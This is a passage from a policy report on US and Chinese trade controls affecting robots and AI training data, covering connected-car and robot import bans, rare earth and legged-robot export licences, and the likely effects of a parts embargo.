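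For these rules to work, someone must also be able to see the data cross a border. Chips are physical goods that leave the seller's hands when shipped, but data can be copied over any internet connection while the original stays in place. At 5 megabits a second, 2,000 hours of video take up 4.5 terabytes, which fit on one hard drive. The driver's decisions over the same 2,000 hours, recorded as five four-byte values ten times a second, take up only 1.4 gigabytes.

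China tries to catch unauthorised copying by making companies keep records of the data they send abroad. The vehicle guidelines require a firm to keep all of this traffic for a week, samples of it for at least a month and logs for three years, in a form that lets inspectors read the contents. These records should expose a careless firm, or an engineer who downloads too much through the official system, but not someone who carries the data out on a hard drive. Copying is even harder to prove once a foreign developer has trained a model on the data. An owner can plant a few false records, such as a street sign that doesn't exist, and later test whether a rival's model has learned them, but the test only works if the owner can query the model.

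Whether a control on data works therefore depends largely on the incentives of whoever holds the data. Tesla kept its video in China because it had a factory, showrooms and a pending application there, and could lose all of them. A foreign port has no such reason to refuse LOGINK, which offers it a free service. Some American companies make their money selling robot data, and some developers in both countries give theirs away. A control would have to reward data holders for refusing to share or carry a penalty worse than a lost sale.

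Even a control that met all these conditions could withhold only data held by the countries imposing it, and no American rule governs what Chinese companies record in China. The US ban on Chinese connected cars already makes it hard for Chinese carmakers to collect American driving data, but it doesn't reduce the video they can collect at home.

If a Chinese developer gets 5 percent of its data from the United States, a perfect American embargo would raise its error rate by about 1.6 percent, based on the learning curve from the inspection example. If half the data were American, the increase would be 23 percent. An embargo would hurt more where the American data show something that can't be found in China, such as American road signs or the layout of American kitchens. A developer needs such data mostly to sell cars and robots in the United States, and Washington can close that market directly.

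## American bans on Chinese connected cars and robots

The United States has closed much of its market to Chinese machines that could record streets, homes and workplaces. The Commerce Department did this for cars in January 2025, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment, did it for new models of mobile robot in July 2026. Both measures restrict deployment, so they can deprive a Chinese developer of data and customers even if it has all the chips it needs. Officials justified them on security and supply grounds, and any effect on AI training is a side effect.

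### Which cars the 2025 rule bars

The Commerce Department relied on a 2019 executive order that lets it block dealings in information and communications technology with foreign adversaries. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), it used this power on passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). The rule concerns the hardware and software through which a car communicates with the outside world, and the software that lets it drive without a person, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explains. It contains three prohibitions:

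- From model year 2027, companies under Chinese or Russian ownership or control may not sell new connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there.
- Also from model year 2027, other carmakers may not use connectivity or automated-driving software from such companies.
- From model year 2030, nobody may import connectivity hardware from them. For parts without a model year, the date is 1 January 2029, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import ban on connected vehicles narrowed with general authorizations*.

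DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026) reports that the software ban began to apply on 17 March 2026. Software that Chinese developers finished before that date is exempt as long as they don't maintain or change it afterwards, according to Hogan Lovells' *US BIS final rule prohibits imports sales of connected vehicles*.

The department has since loosened the rule slightly. It has issued three general authorisations, which let companies do certain things without an individual permit. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Updates Connected Vehicle Rule Authorizations* also describes a registry of approved suppliers. Carmakers may use an otherwise barred product once both the supplier and that specific product are on the registry. Heavier trucks and buses remain outside the rule.

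The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Connected Vehicles* justifies the rule on the grounds that China can compel its companies to share data or allow remote access to cars. Chinese brands sold hardly any cars in the United States when the rule came out, so it cost them little and cut off almost no existing data. It prevents a future fleet of Chinese cars from sending American driving data to China.

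### Which robots the FCC refuses to approve

Most electronic devices need FCC approval before a company can import or sell them in the United States. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that can't get this approval. Under a 2019 law, it must add any equipment that the national security agencies find poses an unacceptable risk, and it can't add anything on its own. On 27 July 2026, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a finding of this kind on robots. The next day, the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list.

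According to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the entry covers a machine that moves over the ground, works at a distance from its operator and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) with its docking station. It must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls the robot. The software can include the weights of an AI model, whether they run on the robot or elsewhere.

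The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* reports that this description covers humanoids, robot dogs, robotic vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, and the transport robots in Amazon's warehouses. The ban exempts cars, drones, medical devices and fixed industrial robots, so a Chinese robot arm bolted to a table in an American plant can still record how it handles parts.

A robot is "foreign-produced" if it fails the test in the Buy American Act, a law on government purchasing. To pass, the robot must be built in the United States, and American parts must make up more than 65 percent of the cost of its parts, or 75 percent from 2029. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* points out that the Act waives the test on parts for ordinary commercial products. If that waiver applies here, a company could assemble a mass-market robot in the United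 States entirely from Chinese parts and still pass the test.

For now, companies may go on importing and selling models that already had approval, and owners may go on using them, according to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026). Makers may update the models' software until at least January 2029, if the update protects consumers from harm. Changes to the hardware need a waiver, and the FCC granted the first one for a robot in October 2026, according to *Covered List Roundup*, a notice from the law firm Wiley.

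The maker of a new foreign robot can ask the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, for conditional approval. It must apply by 1 January 2028, disclose its owners and suppliers, and state how much hiring, new factory space and investment it plans in the United States. The first approvals, on 9 September 2026, went to four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*. TrendForce's *U.S. Unveils Bans Targeting Chinese Robots, Power Inverters* (2026) reports that Reuters' sources expected many other non-Chinese suppliers to get exemptions.

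The decision doesn't affect what federal agencies buy. A defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in July 2026 would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots from foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC adds foreign-produced robotics, power inverters to Covered List*.

### The earlier ban on foreign drones

The FCC had used the same method on drones seven months earlier. On 22 December 2025 it added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to the Covered List. It exempted models the Pentagon had cleared and later also exempted drones that pass the Buy American test.

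Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States then fell by 60 to 70 percent from a year earlier, according to Chinese customs data cited by Tom's Hardware. DJI, the largest Chinese maker, told a court in April that the FCC had blocked 25 of its planned launches for 2026 and revoked the approvals of 14 existing products. DJI is suing over its listing.

The drone case suggests that a ban on new models can reduce imports within months, and that approval for old models may not last. In June 2026 the FCC stopped the import and sale of already approved equipment that it had put on the list in 2024 or earlier, according to Pillsbury, a law firm. It has proposed the same for approved foreign drones that it considers "military-grade". Unitree warns investors that its current robots could face the same restrictions.

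### The security case

The government gave two reasons for the ban in its finding on robots. Production of robots and their parts is concentrated in a few countries, some of which have disrupted American supplies during political disputes. The robots are also vulnerable to hacking and can record a great deal about their surroundings.

K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) lists the incidents behind the second reason. In early 2026, a flaw gave outsiders access to thousands of household robots, including their cameras, microphones and maps of the home. An attack method made public in September 2025, reportedly on Unitree robots, let a hacker take over one robot and use it to look for others nearby. An April 2025 report described a possible backdoor in robot dogs that gave full control over them. The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems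 International, an American trade group, calls the threat "real and documented", according to UC Today's *US Targets Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Hacking Fears*.

These are serious flaws, but the ban does little to fix them. It doesn't remove robots already in homes, and a badly secured robot made in an American factory needs no exemption. Justin Stewart of Consumer Reports notes that the application for a conditional approval has no questions about encryption or authentication.

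The security case is stronger if the worry is about who controls the manufacturer. Beijing could order a Chinese company to hand over recordings or send its robots a harmful update, and good encryption would not prevent that. This risk depends more on who owns the company than on where its products are assembled. The car rule is based on ownership and also bars Chinese software from every new car, whoever builds it. According to Sidley, the robot rule depends only on where the hardware comes from. Robots built from mostly American parts at a Chinese-owned factory in Ohio would fall outside the ban, as would an American robot that ran Chinese software and sent its recordings to Shanghai.

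The robot ban is therefore a weak control on data. To stop recordings from reaching Chinese developers, the government would have to regulate the recordings themselves, including those from American robots and from Chinese robots already in use. The Justice Department's rule on bulk data does not cover the hand-movement data that robot makers want most.

### What Chinese makers lose

*U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026) puts worldwide humanoid shipments at about 15,000 in 2025 and China's market share at roughly 85 percent. Unitree and AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000, while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most. According to ChinaTechNews' *China tech war expands to humanoid robots* (2026), MERICS found that China produced 12,870 humanoids in 2025, and that most went to Chinese laboratories, logistics centres and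 factories. That would be 86 percent of Chan's total, while Xinhua's figure of 14,400 would be 96 percent.

Unitree published its sales by region when it went public in Shanghai in August 2026. The table combines America's shares of its sales, from Ma's *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (2026), with revenue from China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

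| Year | Total revenue (million yuan) | American share | American sales (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 159 | 18.4% | 29 |
| 2024 | 393 | 19.5% | 77 |
| 2025 | 1,700 | 13.3% | 226 |

The American share of Unitree's revenue fell in 2025, but its American sales tripled to about $32 million. Without any American sales, its 2025 revenue would still have been nearly four times its total 2024 revenue. The ban doesn't block these sales yet, because all of Unitree's main robots already have FCC approval.

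The loss of data looks small as well. Suppose that every Chinese maker sold 13.3 percent of its humanoids in the United States and received recordings from all of them. That would be about 1,700 robots, and at two useful hours a day for 300 days they would record a million hours a year. On the learning curve from the inspection example, a developer that lost 13.3 percent of its data would see its error rate rise by about 4 percent:

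(1 − 0.133)^−0.3 ≈ 1.04

A robot that failed ten times in 1,000 attempts would now fail 10.4 times. If the makers' fleets doubled every year, the makers would replace the missing robots in two and a half months. The fleets may well grow faster. TrendForce expects Chinese humanoid output to rise by up to 94 percent in 2026, while China's industry ministry expects more than 100,000 robots, about eight times the 2025 figure.

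Even this estimate assumes that the recordings reach China, which is doubtful. Unitree and Nvidia both say that data from Unitree's American robots stay in the United States. If so, the ban takes no training data away from Unitree.

The effect could grow if Americans bought many more robots. If the United States would otherwise have provided 30 percent of a Chinese maker's data, losing that data would raise the error rate by 11 percent. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at Morningstar, told the Associated Press that the ban removes an important future market. But Li expects that it "will not materially slow China's overall humanoid development", because of the country's manufacturing base and other export markets. Unitree's figures support that view.

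Losing American users may hurt Chinese makers more than losing American revenue. Unitree's most reliable customers are universities, research institutes and other companies that do robotics research, according to ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public*. When a laboratory publishes a better way to make a Unitree robot walk or grasp, Unitree and every owner of that robot can use it. Luong describes a similar digital loop for open-weight models. If American researchers had to switch to other robots, Unitree would lose some of this free work, although researchers elsewhere would continue it.

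### American makers and laboratories

The ban could help American robot makers more than it hurts Chinese ones, because the American makers are so small. If they took 1,700 sales a year from Chinese makers, companies that shipped a few hundred robots each in 2025 could multiply their fleets and the data they get back from customers. Li expects the ban to protect American developers from price competition.

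The ban only helps if customers buy American robots instead of going without. Anton van den Hengel, a professor of machine learning at Adelaide University, told Australia's ABC that a humanoid costs as little as $5,000 in China, and that people struggle to buy similar American technology for four to five times as much. At those prices, the money for 1,700 Chinese robots would buy between 340 and 425 American ones. Fewer working robots would make fewer recordings, so the ban could leave the United States with less robot data in total, though American companies would hold a larger share of it. The rule can also restrict American makers directly, since a new model with too many foreign parts needs an exemption even if an American company designed and assembled it.

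The harm to American laboratories will come gradually. Nvidia has said that Unitree's largest customers are American academic and research institutions. They can still buy Unitree's current robots, including the H2 that Nvidia chose for its research humanoid. In two or three years, though, they may have to work with designs from 2026, when laboratories in Zurich or Tokyo will be able to buy Unitree's newest model.

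American researchers can still get new models through an import exception, but the FCC may soon narrow it. Companies may import up to 4,000 unapproved devices of one model for testing and product development. In July 2026 the FCC proposed to cut this to 40 for equipment on the Covered List, unless its chief engineer allows more. Forty robots are enough to study how a humanoid climbs stairs, but too few for fleet experiments like *Learning from Fleet Experience*, which used up to 96. It's also unclear whether basic research counts as "product development". Another exception allows three devices for personal use. The FCC suggested defining personal use to include non-commercial use by non-profit organisations, which could help universities, but it also asked whether to abolish this exception for listed equipment.

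Some of this burden would be justified if Unitree robots in university buildings were a real espionage risk. A less burdensome way for a laboratory to reduce the risk is to keep its robots off the internet and inspect their software, though households can't be expected to do this. An exemption for laboratories that meet security requirements would fit the government's stated concerns better than a limit of 40 robots.

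### Other markets and allied governments

American bans apply only in the United States, and most foreign demand for Chinese machines comes from other countries. Unitree earned 43.65 percent of its main revenue abroad in 2025, and the United States accounted for less than a third of its foreign sales. Unitree and its Chinese rivals can keep selling new models in the rest of the world. Japan Airlines has started to test a humanoid at Tokyo's Haneda airport, and police in Dubai have used robots on patrol.

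The American market matters even less for cars. China exported almost 6 million vehicles in 2024, and Chinese brands sold practically none of them in the United States. Cars in Brazil, Thailand or Germany encounter roads and drivers that a Chinese developer can't film at home. Local privacy law may limit what data the developer can take back to China, but the American rule does not.

Open-weight models are even harder to keep out, because a robot maker anywhere can download one without importing anything. Chan reports that the American government is considering controls on the use of Chinese open models. These could apply to companies in the United States, but a factory in Vietnam could ignore them.

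China's home market limits what even a complete foreign embargo on its robots could achieve. If every other country copied the American ban and enforced it perfectly, Unitree would lose all its foreign sales, but its Chinese sales alone in 2025 were about two and a half times its total 2024 revenue. If the foreign share of its data matched the foreign share of its revenue, losing that data would raise the error rate by about 19 percent. That would be a real handicap, but a developer could make up for it by roughly doubling its Chinese fleet.

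A complete embargo is unlikely. Washington spent years urging its allies to remove Huawei, one of the first companies on the Covered List, from their mobile networks. The European Union agreed on common measures in January 2020, yet by June 2023 only ten member states had used them to restrict risky suppliers. Mobile networks are few and large, and governments already supervise them. Robots and cars are harder to control because millions of private buyers choose them, often on price. In January 2026, Canada agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff.

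Allied governments that wanted to join would need the legal power to refuse a product because of who made it. In the EU, for example, radio equipment generally has to meet the same technical standards on safety, interference and security wherever it comes from. The governments would also have to agree on what makes a robot Chinese. If one country looked at ownership and another at the place of assembly, a Chinese company could assemble its robots outside China and sell them in the second country. To withhold data as well as sales, the governments would need common rules on where recordings may go. Otherwise, a Chinese developer barred from collecting recordings in one country could buy them in another.

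The present American rule gives allies little reason to cooperate, because it treats their products as foreign too. A robot assembled in the United States would fail the Buy American test if 45 percent of the value of its parts came from America, 35 percent from Japan and Germany, and 20 percent from China. The Pentagon's version of the test, which it uses for its own purchases, also counts parts from partner countries, so the same robot would reach 80 percent and pass. Sidley notes that the robot rule doesn't use this version. Adopting it would be an easy way to reward allies for building a supply chain outside China.

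Allied buyers would also need affordable alternatives to Chinese robots. American and allied manufacturers can't supply these in large numbers until they have enough motors, magnets and precision gears. Many of these parts come from China, which has begun to restrict its own robot exports.

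## Magnets, motors and precision parts: who can restrict whom

A government can also slow another country's robot production by withholding parts. China already requires licences to export the strongest rare earth magnets, which robot motors use, and Germany and Japan could try similar controls on a few precision parts that Chinese robot makers import. The United States makes few of these precision parts, so an American control on them would depend on allies.

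### The parts of a humanoid

A humanoid robot has a few dozen powered joints. In a typical joint, a motor containing magnets turns a shaft quickly but weakly, and a compact set of gears called a reducer makes the movement slower and stronger. Some joints instead use a screw, which turns the motor's rotation into a straight push. Bearings keep friction low, and force sensors measure how hard a limb presses against something.

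| Part | Main makers | How hard they are to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Rare earth magnets | China, with about nine-tenths of world output | very hard |
| Motors | many firms in China, Japan, Europe and the United States | easy for anyone who has the magnets |
| Reducers | Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco (Japan), Green Harmonic (China) | fairly hard, but getting easier |
| Precision screws | Schaeffler (Germany), THK and NSK (Japan), with 90 percent of special ball screws | hard, unless the designer changes the joint |
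| Bearings | SKF (Sweden), Schaeffler, NSK, Timken (US), many Chinese firms | easy for ordinary grades, harder for the most precise |
| Force sensors | ATI (US), several Chinese firms | fairly hard |
| Cameras | Sony (Japan), with about half of image sensor sales; OmniVision (China) | easy |
| Batteries | China, with about three-quarters of lithium-ion cells; South Korea, Japan | possible at a higher price |
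| Processor | Nvidia (US), with partial Chinese substitutes | fairly hard |

The shares are approximate, and the one for screws comes from MERICS. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that replacing every Chinese part in Tesla's second-generation Optimus humanoid would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000. Rhodium concludes that companies in the United States and allied countries can't compete in humanoids today without substantial Chinese content.

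Rhodium also estimates that Chinese companies make up 63 percent of the humanoid supply chain. MERICS gives the same figure as a share of the key companies, not of sales. That count gives a minor gear maker the same weight as a magnet producer that everyone depends on, so it is a poor guide to who could stop whose production.

A humanoid also contains around 1,000 simple chips for jobs such as managing power and controlling motors. According to Rhodium, China's share of global production of these older types of chip rose from about 17 percent in 2015 to 40 percent in 2025. The American controls on training chips don't apply to these older types.

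### What Chinese robot makers still buy abroad

Chinese robot makers depend heavily on European and Japanese companies for high-end parts, according to MERICS. The Chinese ranking that puts China ahead of the United States in key components also puts Japan first and Europe level with China. The Swiss-Swedish company ABB and Japan's FANUC still lead the high end of the industrial robot market.

This dependence is shrinking. Green Harmonic, a company in Suzhou, now sells reducers as good as Harmonic Drive's for 30 percent less, according to the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which Rhodium cites. Precision screws seem to be the most important remaining gap. Their threads must be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre and stay that way through millions of movements under load.

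Making such screws requires very accurate grinding machines, and the best come from Switzerland, Germany and Japan. Governments already control exports of some of these machines. About 40 countries coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose list includes the most accurate multi-axis machine tools. Japan's new export rules for machine tools also took effect in August 2026, according to a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government.

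Most of the parts themselves are free of export controls. The Wassenaar list includes some precision bearings, but only those made of unusual metals such as monel or beryllium, and it generally doesn't cover ordinary robot screws and reducers. A Chinese robot maker can therefore usually buy German screws without trouble, but a Chinese company that wants to copy them may need a foreign export licence to buy the grinding machine.

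### China's licences for rare earths

Neodymium magnets are the strongest in common use, but they weaken as they heat up. A motor in a robot's knee gets hot when the robot carries loads all day, so magnet makers add a little dysprosium or terbium, two scarcer rare earths, to help the magnet withstand heat. China refines nearly all of both. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but they are much weaker, so an equally strong motor would be far heavier.

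In April 2025, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and of magnets that contain them. Musk told investors that month that the licences were affecting production of Optimus, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not go to military uses. Magnet exports in May 2025 were 74 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs data. They recovered later that year as China granted more licences, but Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the requirement is still in force.

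The licences generally apply to magnets but not to finished motors, so a robot maker that can't get magnets may be able to buy complete motors from China instead. That keeps its production going, but it moves the motor-making to China as well.

On 9 October 2025, China's commerce ministry announced much wider export controls on rare earths, lithium batteries and superhard materials. It presented them partly as a response to an American rule of 29 September that extended export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies (Mayer Brown, *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials*, 2025). The Chinese rules covered five more rare earths and, for the first time, applied to goods made outside China. A foreign product with rare earth magnets would need a Chinese licence if controlled rare earths from China made up at least 0.1 percent of its value (Freshfields, *China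 intensifies export controls over rare earths and related technologies*).

The threshold, 0.1 percent of a product's value, is very low. Suppose a German company makes a $300 robot motor with 100 grams of magnets that are 4 percent dysprosium. The threshold would be 30 cents, and the four grams of dysprosium cost more than a dollar, so the company would need Beijing's permission to ship the motor from Germany to the United States. Rhodium thinks that such a rule may be impossible to enforce everywhere, but that threatening to use it against selected companies could be enough to influence their governments.

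The superhard materials, which include synthetic diamond, could also matter for robots because factories use grinding wheels coated with them to finish hardened gears and screws. Controlling exports of these materials would give China some influence over the Japanese and German companies that make the parts China lacks.

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China suspended the October rules for a year. It has since extended the suspension, but only to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States is suspended until 27 January, but that a ban on sales to American military users remains. After the first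 suspension, Pillsbury noted that the legal framework remained intact, so Beijing could bring the rules back quickly.

China also restricts the know-how for making batteries. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes export limits on certain methods for making battery cathodes and extracting lithium. These limits make it harder to set up a rival factory but don't stop anyone from buying a Chinese battery.

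### China's 2026 rules on AI technology and legged robots

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to their list of those whose export is banned or requires permission. Twenty-three concern AI. For example, the proposal would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and require permission to export technology for finding software flaws with AI. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40.

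The proposal would probably affect robots very little. According to Xinhua, a Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted large model on servers abroad, but not to sell access to the model over the internet or put a lightweight version on a device. The rules should therefore not restrict the export of a robot that runs a small model on its onboard chip. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

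The rules of 30 November 2026 target robots directly. Under Announcement No. 63, from the commerce ministry and the customs agency, exporters will need a licence from 29 December for any robot with legs, or with wheels on its legs, that meets any one of the following thresholds.

| Feature | Robot with legs | Robot with wheels on its legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with battery | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
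| Weight without battery | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Stable operation in heat or cold | at 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | the same |
| Communication | by radio set or satellite | the same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Length of jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Height of climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

Unitree advertises a top speed of about 6 metres a second (21.6 km/h) for its industrial robot dog, the B2, so it would need a licence. Two-legged robots are exempt unless they can combine into a controlled machine. The Associated Press's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026) concludes that finished humanoids appear to be broadly exempt.

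Robot joints need a licence if they exceed both 200 newton-metres of torque and 100 newton-metres per kilogram, but only if the maker designed them specially for a controlled robot. That condition should exempt the strongest joint of Unitree's H1 humanoid, which Unitree rates at about 360 newton-metres, because the H1 is a two-legged machine.

The software rules are broader. They apply to programs designed for any kind of legged robot, humanoids included:

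- operating systems
- simulators
- platforms that link robots to computers in the cloud
- systems that collect data and train models

A list of ten restricted technologies includes know-how for dexterous hands, sensors, navigation and groups of robots. The only exemption is for motion control in basic research. A Chinese company that wanted to open a humanoid training ground in Malaysia with its own recording software would probably need a licence for the software but not for the humanoids.

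The list does not include the recordings themselves, so American developers can presumably keep downloading AgiBot's datasets, subject to China's separate rules on data exports. The status of free software for training robots is less clear, because the announcement does not explicitly exempt open-source code.

A ministry spokesperson said the items had obvious military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that China would approve applications that met the rules. Military use is a credible reason to control heavy robot dogs, since Chinese troops showed one with a rifle on its back during a 2024 exercise in Cambodia. It is a weaker reason to require licences for the training software of a humanoid that folds clothes. China may also want to sell the machines while keeping the know-how at home, as other countries do in industries where they are strong.

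Investors expected some harm to Chinese companies, and Unitree's shares fell by as much as 9.2 percent, according to Stan's *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (2026). Beijing could impose much stronger controls by removing the exemption for two-legged robots, which it could do at any time. American software developers rely heavily on Chinese robots, according to Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026).

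### Whether a Western control on parts would slow data collection

Precision screws are the best candidate for a Western control, because three companies in two allied countries make 90 percent of the special ones. Suppose Germany and Japan stopped selling them to Chinese robot makers, who then had to use Chinese screws that wore out sooner. The following numbers are invented. A humanoid has 14 screws, each Chinese screw costs $200, and a set lasts 2,000 hours. A robot at a training ground records for five hours a day on 300 days a year, so it would need new screws every 16 months. The cost per recorded hour would be:

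14 × $200 ÷ 2,000 = $1.40

An hour of teleoperation costs about $39 at a large Chinese site, so the embargo would add at most 4 percent to that cost, plus a technician's time. The loss of accuracy would matter little for most recordings, because an operator who sees the robot's hand drift by a millimetre corrects it, and folding a towel doesn't require millimetre accuracy.

The embargo on screws would leave many data-collection sites unaffected. Unitree's humanoids move their joints through gears and hardly need such screws, while Tesla's Optimus uses them in many joints. Headsets and sensor gloves contain none. Generalist AI collected half a million hours of data mostly without robots, and a Chinese company cut off from foreign screws could do the same.

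A parts embargo would disrupt robots in factories more. A machine that works 20 hours a day, 330 days a year, would wear out the same screws in less than four months, and each repair would interrupt production. If customers then put off buying robots, developers would get fewer of the recordings from real work that Luong's physical loop depends on. The embargo could slow that loop for a few years, though it would affect the training grounds only slightly.

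The length of the delay depends on how quickly Chinese companies learn to make better screws. They already make simpler ones, and an embargo would guarantee them customers for better ones. Chinese companies caught up in reducers even though Japanese reducers were still on sale. Adding grinding machines to the embargo would lengthen the delay, because they are harder to copy, but Chinese factories could keep using the machines they have. Grinding machines also make parts for cars and medical devices, so the German and Japanese governments would have to block a lot of harmless trade or check what each machine produced.

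The United States couldn't do this alone. German and Japanese suppliers would have to give up Chinese customers, and they also have factories in China that export controls wouldn't cover. Their governments would have to accept the lost sales for the sake of an American lead in robots that might do little for their own robot makers.

China would also have an easy way to retaliate. Based on Morgan Stanley's estimate for Optimus, each robot would cost an American company $85,000 more to build without Chinese parts. Over three years of recording at 1,500 hours a year, that adds about $19 an hour, compared with $1.40 for the Chinese company with inferior screws. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since it sets the loss of one foreign part in China against the loss of every Chinese part in America. But China wouldn't have to withhold every part, because the American company could hardly build robots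 at all without magnets.

Recent events make such retaliation plausible. The Shenzhen trade bulletin reports that China tightened exports of drone-related goods to the United States on 5 August 2026, eight days after the American ban on new foreign robots, though the timing alone doesn't prove a connection. China also added 14 EU entities to its export-control list in 2026, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control*.

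### Why controls on chipmaking equipment worked better

Chipmaking equipment is the best example of a control on manufacturing inputs that slowed a competitor. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, and no Chinese company has been able to buy one. Rhodium estimates that Taiwan's TSMC alone has more than 11 times as much capacity for chips more advanced than 7 nanometres as Huawei and SMIC have for 7-nanometre chips.

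The United States could also pressure foreign suppliers, because its export rules can apply to foreign machines that contain American parts or rely on American technology. According to Geopolitechs' *China's new export control regulations*, these rules effectively kept ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron from selling advanced equipment to Chinese customers. German screws and Japanese bearings contain little American technology, so to restrict their sale Washington would have to persuade its allies rather than threaten their companies.

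Even with that advantage, the allies took time to agree. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September, 9 and 11 months after the American rule. Chinese chipmakers used the delay to stock up, and Rhodium describes explosive growth in foreign toolmakers' sales to China in 2023 and early 2024. Robot makers could stock up on screws much more easily, because the 1.4 million needed for 100,000 humanoids would weigh 700 tonnes, at half a kilogram each, and fit in about 30 shipping containers.

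A chipmaking machine also needs spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers for as long as it runs. The MATCH Act, a bill that Congress was considering for the year-end defence budget, would push the Netherlands and Japan to stop providing these for controlled machines already in Chinese factories. Without them, the machines would degrade and eventually fail. A government loses its influence over a screw once it has shipped, because the manufacturer doesn't need to service it.

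China is also replacing foreign chipmaking equipment, but slowly. Foreign suppliers still have about three-quarters of the Chinese market. Based on Rhodium's annual rates, the five largest foreign toolmakers' sales in China fell by about 5 percent in total over the seven quarters after mid-2024, while those of the five largest Chinese toolmakers grew by around 70 percent. The Chinese companies started from a low base, and none can yet match ASML's best machines.

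Retaliation was the weak point even of the American chip controls. China restricted gallium and germanium in 2023 as an early response to them. Rhodium expects that China could answer the MATCH Act by withholding tungsten, molybdenum or magnets, all of which chipmaking equipment makers need. The allies have so far put up with such measures because the controls protect a large lead in an industry central to both AI and weapons. A control on robot screws would risk the same retaliation, and Chinese designers could partly avoid the delay it caused by using gears.

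### Deciding which Chinese parts matter

Cory wants Congress to have the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) study American dependence on Chinese parts systematically, one technology at a time. His model is the rule on connected cars. BIS first considered every component, then learned from industry to separate the operating system and main control software from equipment that only feeds them information. Cory says this process produced a narrower rule that carmakers could accept.

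He contrasts it with a stalled plan to restrict Chinese components in American data centres, for which BIS has not set a clear objective or a timetable. He also wants trade officials, diplomats and the National Security Council involved from the start, so that a rule doesn't undermine trade talks or lose American companies foreign sales without improving security. He would keep bans on foreign control of core functions separate from rules that in effect require companies to buy minor parts at home. The robot ban's Buy American test doesn't make this distinction, because it is based on what parts cost rather than what they do.

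Cory's method would work well for finding parts that could be used to spy on a robot's owner or take over the machine, such as joint controllers that accept software updates over the internet. It would be less useful for finding parts whose loss could stop production. A magnet can't record anything or receive commands, so it would rank near the bottom in an assessment of core control functions, although it is the hardest part to replace. BIS would need a second assessment of how many months a factory could keep running without each part.

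Rhodium recommends that the United States and its allies build up their own magnet supply together. Governments could guarantee purchases and minimum prices so that new producers survive Chinese competition, and agree on tariffs that would rise automatically if China cut off supplies. Rhodium cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years to develop, so a project that began in 2026 would produce its first ore around 2034.

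A stockpile would be quicker. If each humanoid robot contains 3 kilograms of magnets, 100,000 of them would need 300 tonnes, which would cost $30 million at an assumed $100 a kilogram. MP Materials designed its magnet factory in Texas to produce about 1,000 tonnes a year at first, much of it for carmakers. Magnets keep for years, but manufacturers cut them to fit a particular motor, so a robot maker that changed its design might have to replace its stock. The company would also have to build its stock gradually, because the Chinese ministry can refuse a licence for an order that looks too large.
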